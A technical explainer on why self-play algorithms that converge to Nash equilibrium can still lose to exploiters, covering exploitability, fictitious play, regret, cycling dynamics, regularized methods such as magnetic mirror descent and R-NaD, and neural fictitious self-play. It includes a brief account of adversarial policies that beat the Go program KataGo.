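# Why algorithms that converge to Nash equilibrium in self-play can still lose to exploiters

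## What an exploiter is and what a Nash equilibrium guarantees

In self-play, a learning algorithm plays a game against copies or past versions of itself and adjusts its strategy as it goes. It suits games in which two players have opposed interests, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Some versions provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (one per player) from which no player gains by switching alone. In these two-player games, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent. Yet programs trained by self-play, and algorithms with convergence proofs, have lost heavily to exploiters, which are opponents that researchers designed to beat them.

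*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, an attack on KataGo, a self-play program that was then the strongest publicly available Go player. The adversary, trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human. It lost to most amateurs but beat KataGo by luring it into blunders. KataGo's training only resembles the idealised self-play that the theorems cover, but *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar weakness in Online Outcome Sampling, an algorithm that does have a proof. This algorithm computes its strategy during play, and its inventors had shown that it approaches an equilibrium strategy as its search time grows. An adversary could still exploit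 it in two small games.

The convergence theorems are correct, even though algorithms that satisfy them can still lose to exploiters. To see how both can be true, it helps to state exactly what a Nash equilibrium guarantees and to which players.

### Two small games

In matching pennies, two players each choose Heads or Tails in secret. If the choices match, the first player wins 1 and the second loses 1; if they differ, the payoffs are the other way round. Rock-paper-scissors has three actions, and the row player's payoffs are these:

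| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. A player who always picks the same action in either game is easy to beat, so good play needs a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with a set probability for each. An example is playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each.

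A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against a fixed opponent strategy. For example, paper is the best response to a player who always plays rock. A player never needs to randomise to best-respond, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the strategies in it and cannot exceed the best of them. Randomising instead protects a player against the worst case. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where any deterministic strategy has a worst-case payoff of −1, while playing each move with equal probability has a worst-case payoff of 0.

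In a two-player zero-sum game, the most that the first player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent equals the least that the second player can hold the first player to. John von Neumann proved this result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. The shared number is called the game value. It is 0 in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but many games favour one seat (the role of first or second player), so their value is positive for one player and negative for the other.

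A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

Larger games unfold over many moves, often with hidden information, and a strategy must cover every situation in which the player might have to act. Each situation is an information state, which is everything the player knows at a decision point, such as its own cards and the bets so far. Suppose that one player in rock-paper-scissors chooses first and hides the choice under a cup. The other player is in the same information state whichever of the three choices is under the cup, so that player must use the same probabilities in all three cases. A strategy for a sequential game gives one set of probabilities for each information state. Schmid counts about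 3 × 10¹⁴ information states in limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

### Why an exact equilibrium strategy is safe

Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. The second player's payoff is then −u(x, y). Let X and Y be a pair of equilibrium strategies and let v be the game value, which equals u(X, Y). For every strategy x and every strategy y:

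u(X, y) ≥ u(X, Y) = v

u(x, Y) ≤ u(X, Y) = v

The inequality for u(X, y) holds because Y is a best response to X. In a zero-sum game, the second player's best response minimizes the first player's payoff, so any other y leaves the first player with at least as much. The inequality for u(x, Y) likewise holds because X is a best response to Y. Suppose a player uses X in the first seat and Y in the second, and takes each seat equally often. Their expected total over one game in each seat is u(X, y) − u(x, Y), which is at least v − v = 0, so no opponent can come out ahead on average.

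The proof holds for any opponent, whether a person or a neural network, even one that knows X and Y exactly. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help the opponent guess the next random draw. Remembering past games doesn't help either, as long as the equilibrium player draws independently in each game, because the inequalities apply to each game separately.

The guarantee holds only on average. A player who mixes evenly in rock-paper-scissors still loses a third of rounds on average, and wins another third, against any opponent. The guarantee also protects against losing on average but doesn't ensure winning. The same even mixture has an expected payoff of exactly 0 against an opponent who always plays rock.

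A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but the players don't need to coordinate on one, because each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees them at least the game value whatever the opponent does. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) states that the first player's strategy from one equilibrium and the second player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium.

### Exploitability

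Few algorithms reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off a pair of strategies is. Take any pair (x, y) and let each player in turn switch to a best response while the other stays put. The first player gains max u(x′, y) − u(x, y), where the maximum runs over all strategies x′. The second player gains u(x, y) − min u(x, y′). In the sum of the two gains the term u(x, y) cancels, and half of what remains is the exploitability:

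exploitability(x, y) = ½ [ max u(x′, y) − min u(x, y′) ]

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) interprets exploitability as the expected return of a worst-case opponent that plays half its games in each seat. Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

Consider a player who chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Against this player:

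- paper earns 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- rock earns 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- scissors earns 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time, which gains an average of 0.25 points per round. If the player uses the same strategy in both seats, each best response gains 0.25, so the exploitability is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. At a dollar per round, an exploiter can expect to win about 250 dollars over a thousand rounds. Always playing rock in both seats has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game.

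Some papers report the sum of the two gains, called NashConv, instead of half the sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction study built on a widely used library of games, distinguishes the two measures and notes that original papers may use either. Many authors do not distinguish them. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines exploitability as the sum, and Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, computes NashConv but calls it exploitability. By this definition the rock-heavy player scores 0.5. The factor of two can reverse a ranking if someone copies numbers from papers with different definitions into the same table.

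Averaging the players' gains can also hide how much one of them could gain by switching strategies. If the rock-heavy player faces an opponent who mixes evenly, the rock-heavy player has nothing to gain by switching, but the opponent can gain 0.25, so the exploitability of the pair is 0.125. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the average, gives the general bound that if the average gain over n players is at most ε, a single player may still gain up to nε. With two players, that is twice the reported figure, as in this example.

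Exploitability measures only a strategy's worst case. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, though the first is much better at chess. The Go program KataGo was much like the first program, because it beat professionals but lost almost every game to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

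### Frozen strategies and learning algorithms

People say that someone "exploited an algorithm" about two quite different experiments, and much confusion about convergence proofs comes from mixing them up.

Researchers can test a trained strategy by freezing it and training an exploiter against it. Because the frozen player no longer changes, the exploiter faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo this way. Their adversary played many games against a fixed copy, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network on any position without seeing its weights. This setup matches the situation of a finished program that anyone can download. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on versions of KataGo with added defences. Some of these versions held off the older attacks, but none withstood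 adversaries trained against a frozen copy of the defended program itself. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same kind of test to two-player Atari games, training new opponents to exploit the policies that each learning method had produced.

Training an exploiter against a frozen agent gives only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because the exploiter may not find the best response. Its failure to win therefore doesn't prove that the agent is unexploitable. In small games a computer can find the exact best response and calculate exploitability from it, but this is infeasible in Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² positions.

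In the other experiment, the algorithm keeps learning while its opponent plays against it. The opponent faces a rule that turns past play into the next strategy, rather than a fixed strategy. It can therefore choose its moves to influence which strategies the algorithm plays later.

Matching pennies shows how much this changes. Suppose the learner wins on a match and always best-responds to the opponent's record so far, choosing Heads when the record is even. In the first round the learner plays Heads, and the opponent plays Tails and wins. The record now favours Tails, so the learner plays Tails, and the opponent plays Heads and wins again. The record is then even and the cycle repeats, so the opponent wins every round by alternating.

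Regret puts a number on the learner's failure. It is how much more the best single fixed strategy would have earned, in hindsight, than the learner did. If uₜ(a) is the payoff that action a would have earned in round t, and πₜ is the strategy the learner actually used, then the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(πₜ)

with both sums running over the T rounds. After 100 rounds the learner has lost 100 points. Heads every time would have broken even, so the regret is 100, or 1 per round, and it never shrinks. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round goes to zero against every opponent, and this learner is plainly not one. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, studied learners of this type, whose behaviour depends only on counts of the opponent's past actions. They proved that an opponent's extra profit from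 steering them can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the payoffs in each round are bounded.

When both players follow the learner's rule, the procedure is fictitious play, the ancestor of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies it has used provably converges to equilibrium, which in matching pennies is an even mixture. No exploiter can profit in expectation against a player who always uses that mixture, but an opponent who spots the pattern can win every round against a player who keeps following the rule. The convergence proof covers only the average, not the strategy the rule plays in each round.

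An algorithm can score perfectly on the frozen test and still lose to an exploiter in actual play. Šustr and colleagues show this with a variant of matching pennies in which, after the first player has chosen, a public coin toss puts the second player into one of two information states. The second player's strategy is an equilibrium strategy whenever the probabilities of Heads in the two states average one half, as when it plays Heads in one and Tails in the other. Their algorithm, PlayCache, plays Heads in whichever state comes up first and Tails in the other, and repeats those choices from then on. Querying it in both states gives Heads for one and Tails for the other, a strategy with zero exploitability. But PlayCache always plays Heads in its first match, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win that match by also playing Heads.

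The damage here is limited to a single match, after which PlayCache behaves like a fixed equilibrium strategy. Online Outcome Sampling can do much worse, because its decisions may each be consistent with some equilibrium but not all with the same one. For such algorithms, Šustr and colleagues propose a different standard called soundness, which requires an algorithm to earn at least as much on average as a fixed equilibrium strategy would over a series of matches against any opponent. If the algorithm's strategy never changes, soundness and exploitability are equivalent.

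The safety proof therefore applies only if the strategy being played is an exact equilibrium strategy. An exploiter can win up to the remaining gap against an approximate equilibrium, and a theorem about the average strategy over training does not apply to a program that plays its latest strategy or keeps learning. The proof also requires two players with exactly opposed payoffs, because it relies on the opponent's best response being the worst case for the equilibrium player. If payoffs are not zero-sum, an opponent may accept a loss in order to inflict a bigger one. If there are three players, two may change strategy together, and the definition of equilibrium only rules out gains from changing alone.

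## Why average play converges while current play keeps cycling

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to find equilibria by simulating repeated play. A run goes as follows:

1. In the first round, each player picks any action.
2. Before every later round, each player divides the opponent's counts by the number of rounds so far. The result is the opponent's average strategy.
3. Each player picks a best response to that average. A tie-breaking rule chooses between equally good actions.
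4. Both players add the new actions to the counts and go back to step 2.

The algorithm's output is the pair of average strategies. The actions from the last round are only a by-product, but a program that deployed its newest strategy would play them.

### Six rounds of matching pennies

The matcher wins when the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins otherwise. Suppose both players start with Heads and choose Heads whenever the two actions look equally good.

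| Round | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Matcher's record (Heads–Tails) | Mismatcher's record (Heads–Tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 2–0 | 1–1 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 3–0 | 1–2 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | 3–1 | 1–3 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 3–2 | 1–4 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | 3–3 | 1–5 |

The mismatcher switches to Tails at once, because the matcher's record shows only Heads. The matcher switches to Tails in round 4, after Tails takes the lead in the mismatcher's record. The matcher then wins three rounds in a row, because the mismatcher keeps playing Tails while Heads still leads in the matcher's record.

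After six rounds the matcher's average is 50/50, which no opponent can exploit. The mismatcher's average is one sixth Heads and five sixths Tails, so an exploiter who takes the matcher's seat and always plays Tails wins 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 per round. The exploitability of the pair is the average of the two gains, (0 + 2/3)/2 = 1/3.

The moves are much easier to exploit than either average. Each move is a single action with no randomness, so the current pair's exploitability is always 1, the highest possible in this game.

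The cycling does not die out either. If play continues, the matcher plays 3 Heads, 7 Tails, 11 Heads, 15 Tails and 19 Heads, each run four rounds longer than the last. The lead of Tails in the mismatcher's record reaches 4 after 6 rounds, 8 after 28, 12 after 66 and 16 after 120. The lead keeps growing, but the number of rounds grows faster, so the exploiter's gain per round against the mismatcher's average strategy falls from 2/3 to 16/120, or about 0.13.

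### Regret against the self-play partner

An identity explains why averages can improve while the moves behind them do not. Let xₜ and yₜ be the strategies that the two players use in round t, for T rounds, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages. As before, u(x, y) is the first player's average payoff. The first player's average regret is

r₁ = max u(x, ȳ) − (1/T) Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ)

The average ȳ appears here because playing one strategy x against y₁, y₂ and so on in turn earns the same, on average, as playing x against their mixture. The second player's payoff is −u, so the second player's average regret is

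r₂ = (1/T) Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min u(x̄, y)

Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs that the players actually received:

r₁ + r₂ = max u(x, ȳ) − min u(x̄, y)

The right-hand side is the sum of the best responses' gains against the two average strategies, which is twice the pair's exploitability. The terms cancel only because one player's gain is the other's loss.

In the six rounds above, the matcher won four and lost two, for a total of 2. Always playing Tails would have earned 4, so the matcher's regret is 2/6 per round. The mismatcher lost 2 in total and would have broken even with either fixed action, so its regret is also 2/6 per round. The two regrets sum to 2/3, which exactly matches the total gain from best responses against the two average strategies.

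Both regrets in the identity are calculated on the particular sequence of moves the self-play partner made. A no-regret algorithm's average regret vanishes against any opponent, including its partner. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2017) gives the standard result that the average play of two such algorithms converges to equilibrium in one-shot zero-sum games. Fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm, as its losses to the alternating opponent showed, but its average play still converges because its regret against a partner following the same rule goes to zero. A proof of convergence in self-play therefore does not guarantee the learner's results against any other opponent during training.

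The two players must also measure regret over the same pairs of strategies, and programs that update the players in turn break this condition. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) reproduces a counterexample in which the first player earns 1 if both choose action 1, and nothing otherwise. Both players alternate between actions 0 and 1. The first player's regret is calculated from rounds in which their actions match, and the second player's from pairs in which the first player has already switched to the next action. Both regrets are zero, yet a player who always chooses 1 gains half a point per round against the second player's average strategy.

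Sequential games such as poker have too many complete strategies to compare in hindsight, so counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate no-regret learner at every information state. Each learner scores an action by its counterfactual value, which is the payoff that follows, weighted by the probability that the opponent and the cards would lead to that state if the player were trying to reach it. The usual learner, regret matching, plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. If these local regrets shrink, so does the regret of the whole strategy, and the identity then makes the average strategy converge. The scoring matters because Kovařík and Lisý constructed a no-regret learner that ends far from equilibrium when it instead uses the payoffs it observes at each decision point. A faster variant,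 CFR+, essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015. It updates the players in turn, and its original proof overlooked the problem described above. Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by showing that each update does at least as well as the strategy it replaces. Both algorithms output an average, and CFR+ gives later strategies more weight.

### How quickly the average converges

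Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play in any two-player zero-sum game, the players' summed gains from best responding to each other's average strategies go to zero. Her argument also implies a bound on the convergence rate, which looks very pessimistic. If the players have m and n actions, the summed gains after t rounds shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant. This gives the square-root rate seen in matching pennies when each player has two actions, but only t^(−1/38) when each has twenty.

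Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the square-root rate, t^(−1/2), holds in every game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gave the first counterexample. In its game, both players pick one of n actions, and the row player wins 1 if the picks agree and 0 otherwise. Daskalakis and Pan built a run in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n), by nesting slow runs of the game with n − 1 actions inside the game with n. The construction depends on breaking ties in the most harmful way at each step. Their simulations with random tie-breaking still suggested the square-root rate, so a weaker version of the conjecture, with a fixed tie-breaking rule or no ties, remained open.

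Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved the weaker version too, using a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, where fictitious play produces 1 rock, 3 papers, 5 scissors, 7 rocks and so on. When both players make identical moves in a symmetric game, the gap is twice the best action's total payoff divided by t, and in rock-paper-scissors that total grows like the square root of t. Wang coupled three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play stays in one copy for a long phase before moving to the next. The payoffs from the active copy undo the progress made in the others, so each phase behaves as though fictitious play had restarted. The best action's total payoff then grows like t^(2/3), and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

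Convergence can be even slower. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved that for every whole number k ≥ 2 there is a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds at the square-root rate, ten thousand times as many in their 20-action game for k = 4, and ten billion times as many in their 116-action game for k = 10. The square-root rate does hold for some families of games, including generalized rock-paper-scissors under suitable starting and tie-breaking conditions, but nobody has a general description of the games where it holds.

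Convergence also has a weaker meaning here than the word suggests. Robinson's theorem brings the averages close to the set of equilibria, and a game may have many. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games like this one, in which the row player receives the amounts shown:

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

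The column player's only equilibrium strategy is Safe, and the row player may play Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Moon proved that in such games the row player's average never settles on a single equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule, if the players start without prior beliefs. An exploiter gains nothing from this drift, because no strategy in that range can be exploited. But a run set to stop only when the average stops moving may never end.

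### Why the current strategy goes in circles

The simplest form of self-play drops the averaging and has each player best-respond to the opponent's latest strategy. In matching pennies, if both players start with Heads, play goes through (Heads, Heads), (Heads, Tails), (Tails, Tails) and (Tails, Heads), and then repeats. It can't settle at the equilibrium, because this rule always outputs a single action and the equilibrium is a mixture.

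When players respond only to their opponent's last move, averaging their play afterwards may not give an equilibrium. Suppose that rock beating scissors pays 2 instead of 1. Two players who both start with rock still move together from rock to paper to scissors and back, so their average is one third of each. But this game's equilibrium is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors, and an exploiter who always plays rock wins an average of 1/3 per round against the even mixture. Fictitious play does approach the equilibrium of this game, because each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves.

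Play can cycle even when strategies change gradually rather than jumping between pure strategies. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, changes its strategy gradually because it plays each action with probability proportional to e^(ηS), where S is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η is a step size. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses a continuous-time version of a family of algorithms that includes this one. Each player's average regret falls in proportion to 1/t against any opponent. Yet in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every run repeatedly returns close to its starting point.

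The proof uses a quantity that stays constant during play. In matching pennies, let p and q be the two players' current probabilities of Heads. This quantity is then equivalent to p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which equals 0.0625 at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half. If the matcher starts at 80% Heads and the mismatcher at 50%, it equals 0.04 and stays there, so the players can never reach the equilibrium. The exploitability of their current strategies never drops below its starting value of 0.3, although the exploitability of their average strategies goes to zero.

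Real algorithms take discrete steps. Each step follows a straight line where the continuous path would curve, so the strategies land slightly further from equilibrium. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) showed that multiplicative weights moves away from an equilibrium that uses every action. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proved that with any constant step size the strategies approach the boundary of the strategy space, where some action has probability zero. In matching pennies, this means that at least one player is eventually always close to playing a single action, so the exploitability of the current pair is close to one half or higher.

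The payoffs of these games cause the cycling. How much better Heads is than Tails for the matcher depends only on how far the mismatcher is from 50/50, so the payoffs don't push the matcher back when its own strategy drifts. The same holds for the mismatcher. Each player reacts only to the other's error, so their strategies swing around the equilibrium like a pendulum without friction.

### How regularization makes the current strategy converge

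Regularization supplies the friction. It adds a penalty that grows as a player's strategy moves away from a reference strategy, so that a player's own drift now has a cost. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, built magnetic mirror descent (MMD) on this idea. At each step, each player replaces the current strategy πₜ with the strategy π that maximizes

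Σₐ π(a) qₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, ρ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) measures how far π is from ρ, and is zero only if they are the same. The three terms do different work:

- **Payoff.** Σₐ π(a) qₜ(a) is the average payoff of π when action a earns qₜ(a) against the opponent's current strategy. With this term alone, the player would jump to a best response, as in the simplest form of self-play.
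- **Magnet.** α KL(π, ρ) pulls the player towards a reference strategy ρ, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. It is often the even mixture. The temperature α sets the strength of the pull.
- **Step size.** (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) penalizes large changes from the current strategy. A larger η permits bigger steps.

The maximization has an exact solution:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηqₜ(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

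If α is zero, the magnet disappears and the formula becomes multiplicative weights, which weights every past round equally and spirals outwards. If α is positive, the outer exponent is below 1, so MMD shrinks the influence of all earlier payoffs a little at every step, and the swings die down.

Sokota and colleagues proved that in one-shot games the current strategies of both players converge exponentially fast, as long as η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Each step multiplies the bound on the remaining distance by 1/(1 + ηα). Halving α also halves the largest allowed η, so it roughly quadruples the number of steps needed. The proof extends to sequential games if the players represent their strategies in a special form. Deep-learning programs instead apply the update separately at each information state. That version also converged in small games such as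 Leduc poker, but without a proof.

The process generally converges to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Setting πₜ₊₁ equal to πₜ in the formula shows that it stops where π(a) is proportional to ρ(a)e^(q(a)/α). When the magnet ρ is uniform, game theorists call this point a quantal response equilibrium. Better actions get more probability there, but worse ones keep some.

The shift can be large. For example, in matching pennies where the matcher wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show Heads, both players choose Heads one third of the time at the Nash equilibrium. This guarantees the matcher an average of 1/3 per round. With an even magnet and α ≈ 1.44, MMD settles where the matcher plays Heads half the time and the mismatcher one third. Against this mismatcher, Heads and Tails earn the matcher the same, so only the magnet affects its choice, and it favours 50/50. The mismatcher would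 earn more by always playing Tails, but the penalty for moving away from the magnet prevents this. An exploiter has no such penalty, so it can always play Tails and hold the matcher to an average of 0 instead of 1/3. More training can't fix this, because the strategies have already stopped changing. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that the exploitability of MMD with a fixed magnet stays above zero in the limit.

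Sokota and colleagues tried two remedies in small games, gradually lowering the temperature and moving the magnet, and with each the current strategies approached a Nash equilibrium. Moving the magnet has stronger theory behind it. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) developed the principle behind Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) as an alternative to averaging, which is hard to do with neural networks. R-NaD puts the penalty into the rewards instead of the update. A player who picks an action more often than the reference strategy, which serves as the magnet, loses reward, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. The current strategies then converge to an equilibrium of the altered game, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Perolat and colleagues proved that the resulting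 sequence of equilibria converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for a procedure that runs MMD until it converges, moves the magnet to the result, and repeats. If the game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, each round brings the strategies strictly closer to it, as measured by a divergence like KL. Exploitability can still rise from one round to the next. In the altered matching pennies, the matcher's share of Heads is 50%, 42%, 34% and 30% after the first four rounds, overshooting its equilibrium value of one third before it comes back. The exploitability of the pair of strategies rises from about 0.09 after the third round to about 0.13 after the fourth.

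NashPG is the practical version of this scheme. Both players improve by an ordinary policy-gradient method, which makes a neural network more likely to choose actions that earned more than expected, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference strategy. After a fixed number of updates, the latest strategy becomes the new reference. The code differs by about 20 lines from standard self-play with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning method.

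The theorem does not apply to this version of NashPG, which stops each round before it has fully converged and replaces the divergence in the proof with a penalty averaged over the situations that come up in play. The theorem also doesn't allow for games in which every equilibrium leaves some action unused. R-NaD has a similar gap because its guarantee assumes that the program solves every round exactly. In tests by Yu and colleagues, too little regularization let training noise degrade all three methods, while too much slowed NashPG and R-NaD and left MMD further from equilibrium.

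## How neural fictitious self-play learns an average strategy

In each round of fictitious play, each player finds a best response to the opponent's average strategy and adds that response to their own average. In matching pennies, a pair of counters is enough for both steps. Poker has far too many information states for counters, so neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) uses one neural network to learn the best response and another to learn the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced NFSP as a way to approach a Nash equilibrium through self-play, without hand-built knowledge of the game. Averaging is harder in a game with several moves, because a player can't average two strategies by averaging their probabilities at each decision.

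### Averaging strategies in a multi-step game

Averaging two strategies means picking one at random before the game and following it to the end. Suppose the first strategy reaches a certain information state with probability 0.9 and always plays action *a* there, while the second reaches it with probability 0.1 and always plays *b*. Over 200 games, 100 with each strategy, the player reaches the state 90 times with the first and 10 times with the second, and so plays *a* in 90 of the 100 visits. Averaging the two strategies' action probabilities at that state, without weighting them by how often each strategy gets there, would make the player choose *a* only 50% of the time.

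An exploiter can profit from the mistake. Suppose the opponent must guess the action, and wins 1 for correctly guessing a and 9 for correctly guessing b. On average, either guess wins 0.9 against the 90/10 mixture, but guessing b wins 4.5 against the 50/50 mixture.

The general rule uses the reach probability x(s), which is the product of the probabilities that a strategy gives to the player's own earlier actions on the way to state s. If strategies π₁ and π₂ have weights λ₁ and λ₂, their average σ plays action a at s with probability

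σ(s, a) = [λ₁x₁(s)π₁(s, a) + λ₂x₂(s)π₂(s, a)] / [λ₁x₁(s) + λ₂x₂(s)]

In the example this is (0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The opponent's moves and the deal of the cards also affect whether play reaches s, but they affect both strategies equally, so they cancel. At the player's first decision both reach probabilities are 1, so the plain average is correct, and the two averages can differ only later in the game.

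The identity linking regret to exploitability holds only if playing against the average strategy earns the same as playing against each past strategy in turn. This is true of the reach-weighted average but generally not of the plain average. Averaging over a list of every complete plan for the game would also work, but a player with only 20 two-way decisions has more than a million plans.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, turned the rule into an update for fictitious play. If π is the average so far, β the new best response and α the weight of the new response in the average, then at each state the average moves towards β by the fraction

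w(s) = αx_β(s) / [(1 − α)x_π(s) + αx_β(s)]

In the tenth round, α is 1/10. If the average strategy reaches a state in one game out of ten and the new best response always reaches it, w is 0.1 / (0.09 + 0.1), or about 0.53, so this single response moves the probabilities there more than halfway to its own. The probabilities don't change in a state that the new response never reaches.

Heinrich and colleagues compared this reach-weighted update with an earlier version of fictitious play that moves the strategy at every state by the same fraction, 1/(t + 1). They used Leduc hold'em, a research version of poker with six cards, two betting rounds and at most two raises per round. They ran each method five times, for 400,000 iterations each time. The equal-step version was noisy, while every run of the reach-weighted version got much closer to equilibrium.

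Both of those methods visit every state of the game in every iteration, which limits them to small games. Sampling avoids this and applies the reach weights automatically. If a player plays the same number of whole games with each past strategy and records every state and action, the record contains 90 a's and 10 b's for the state in the example. Any method that learns the frequencies in that record learns the correct average. Heinrich and colleagues tested a sampled method built on this idea in a poker endgame with about 10 million states but only about 4,000 information states. It reached 0.11 in 30 seconds, while exact fictitious play was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. (These figures are the sum of the two players' gains, twice the exploitability as defined earlier.) In six-card Leduc, the exact method did much better than the sampled one.

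### Two networks and two memories

An NFSP agent holds a best-response network, an average-strategy network and a separate memory for each. Two agents, one per seat, play each other and repeat these steps:

1. At the start of each game, each agent picks the strategy it will follow to the end: its best response with probability 0.1, its average strategy with probability 0.9.
2. After every move, the agent stores the information state, the action, the reward and the next information state in its first memory.
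3. If the agent is following its best response in this game, it also stores the information state and the action in its second memory.
4. At regular intervals, the agent trains each network on random samples from the corresponding memory. In Leduc it made two updates per network for every 128 steps of play.

The best-response network is a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learner that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + max Q′(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action, where Q′ is an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. The agent's best response is the action with the highest estimate, apart from random exploratory moves, which fell from 6% of moves to zero in Leduc. Q-learning can learn the value of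 the best action from games in which the agent played differently, so every game goes into the first memory.

That memory is circular, so once full it overwrites its oldest entries. In Leduc it held the latest 200,000 transitions. Recent games are the right ones to learn from because the opponent mostly plays its average strategy, and the latest average already reflects the opponent's whole history of play.

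The average-strategy network learns to predict the actions the agent took when playing its best responses. Its loss is −log Π(s, a), averaged over the state-action pairs in memory, where Π(s, a) is the probability the network gives to the stored action. For any one state, this loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the action frequencies in memory, so if one action was stored 90 times and another 10 times, the network learns probabilities of 90% and 10%.

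The second memory, unlike the first, is a reservoir, because old best responses must count as much as new ones. Once its K places are full, the nth entry to arrive gets in with probability K/n and replaces a random existing one. Every entry that has ever arrived then has the same chance, K/n, of being in the memory. The Leduc reservoir had 2 million places, so after 20 million arrivals the first entry and the latest each had a one in ten chance of being in it. A circular memory of the same size would have overwritten the first 18 million.

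The design is still in use. *RoboStriker* (2026), a system for humanoid robot boxing, pairs a best-response policy with an average policy and fills the average policy's memory by the same reservoir rule. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also trains an average-strategy network from a reservoir, though its method is based on regret minimization rather than fictitious play.

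### Why the agents mix in their best responses

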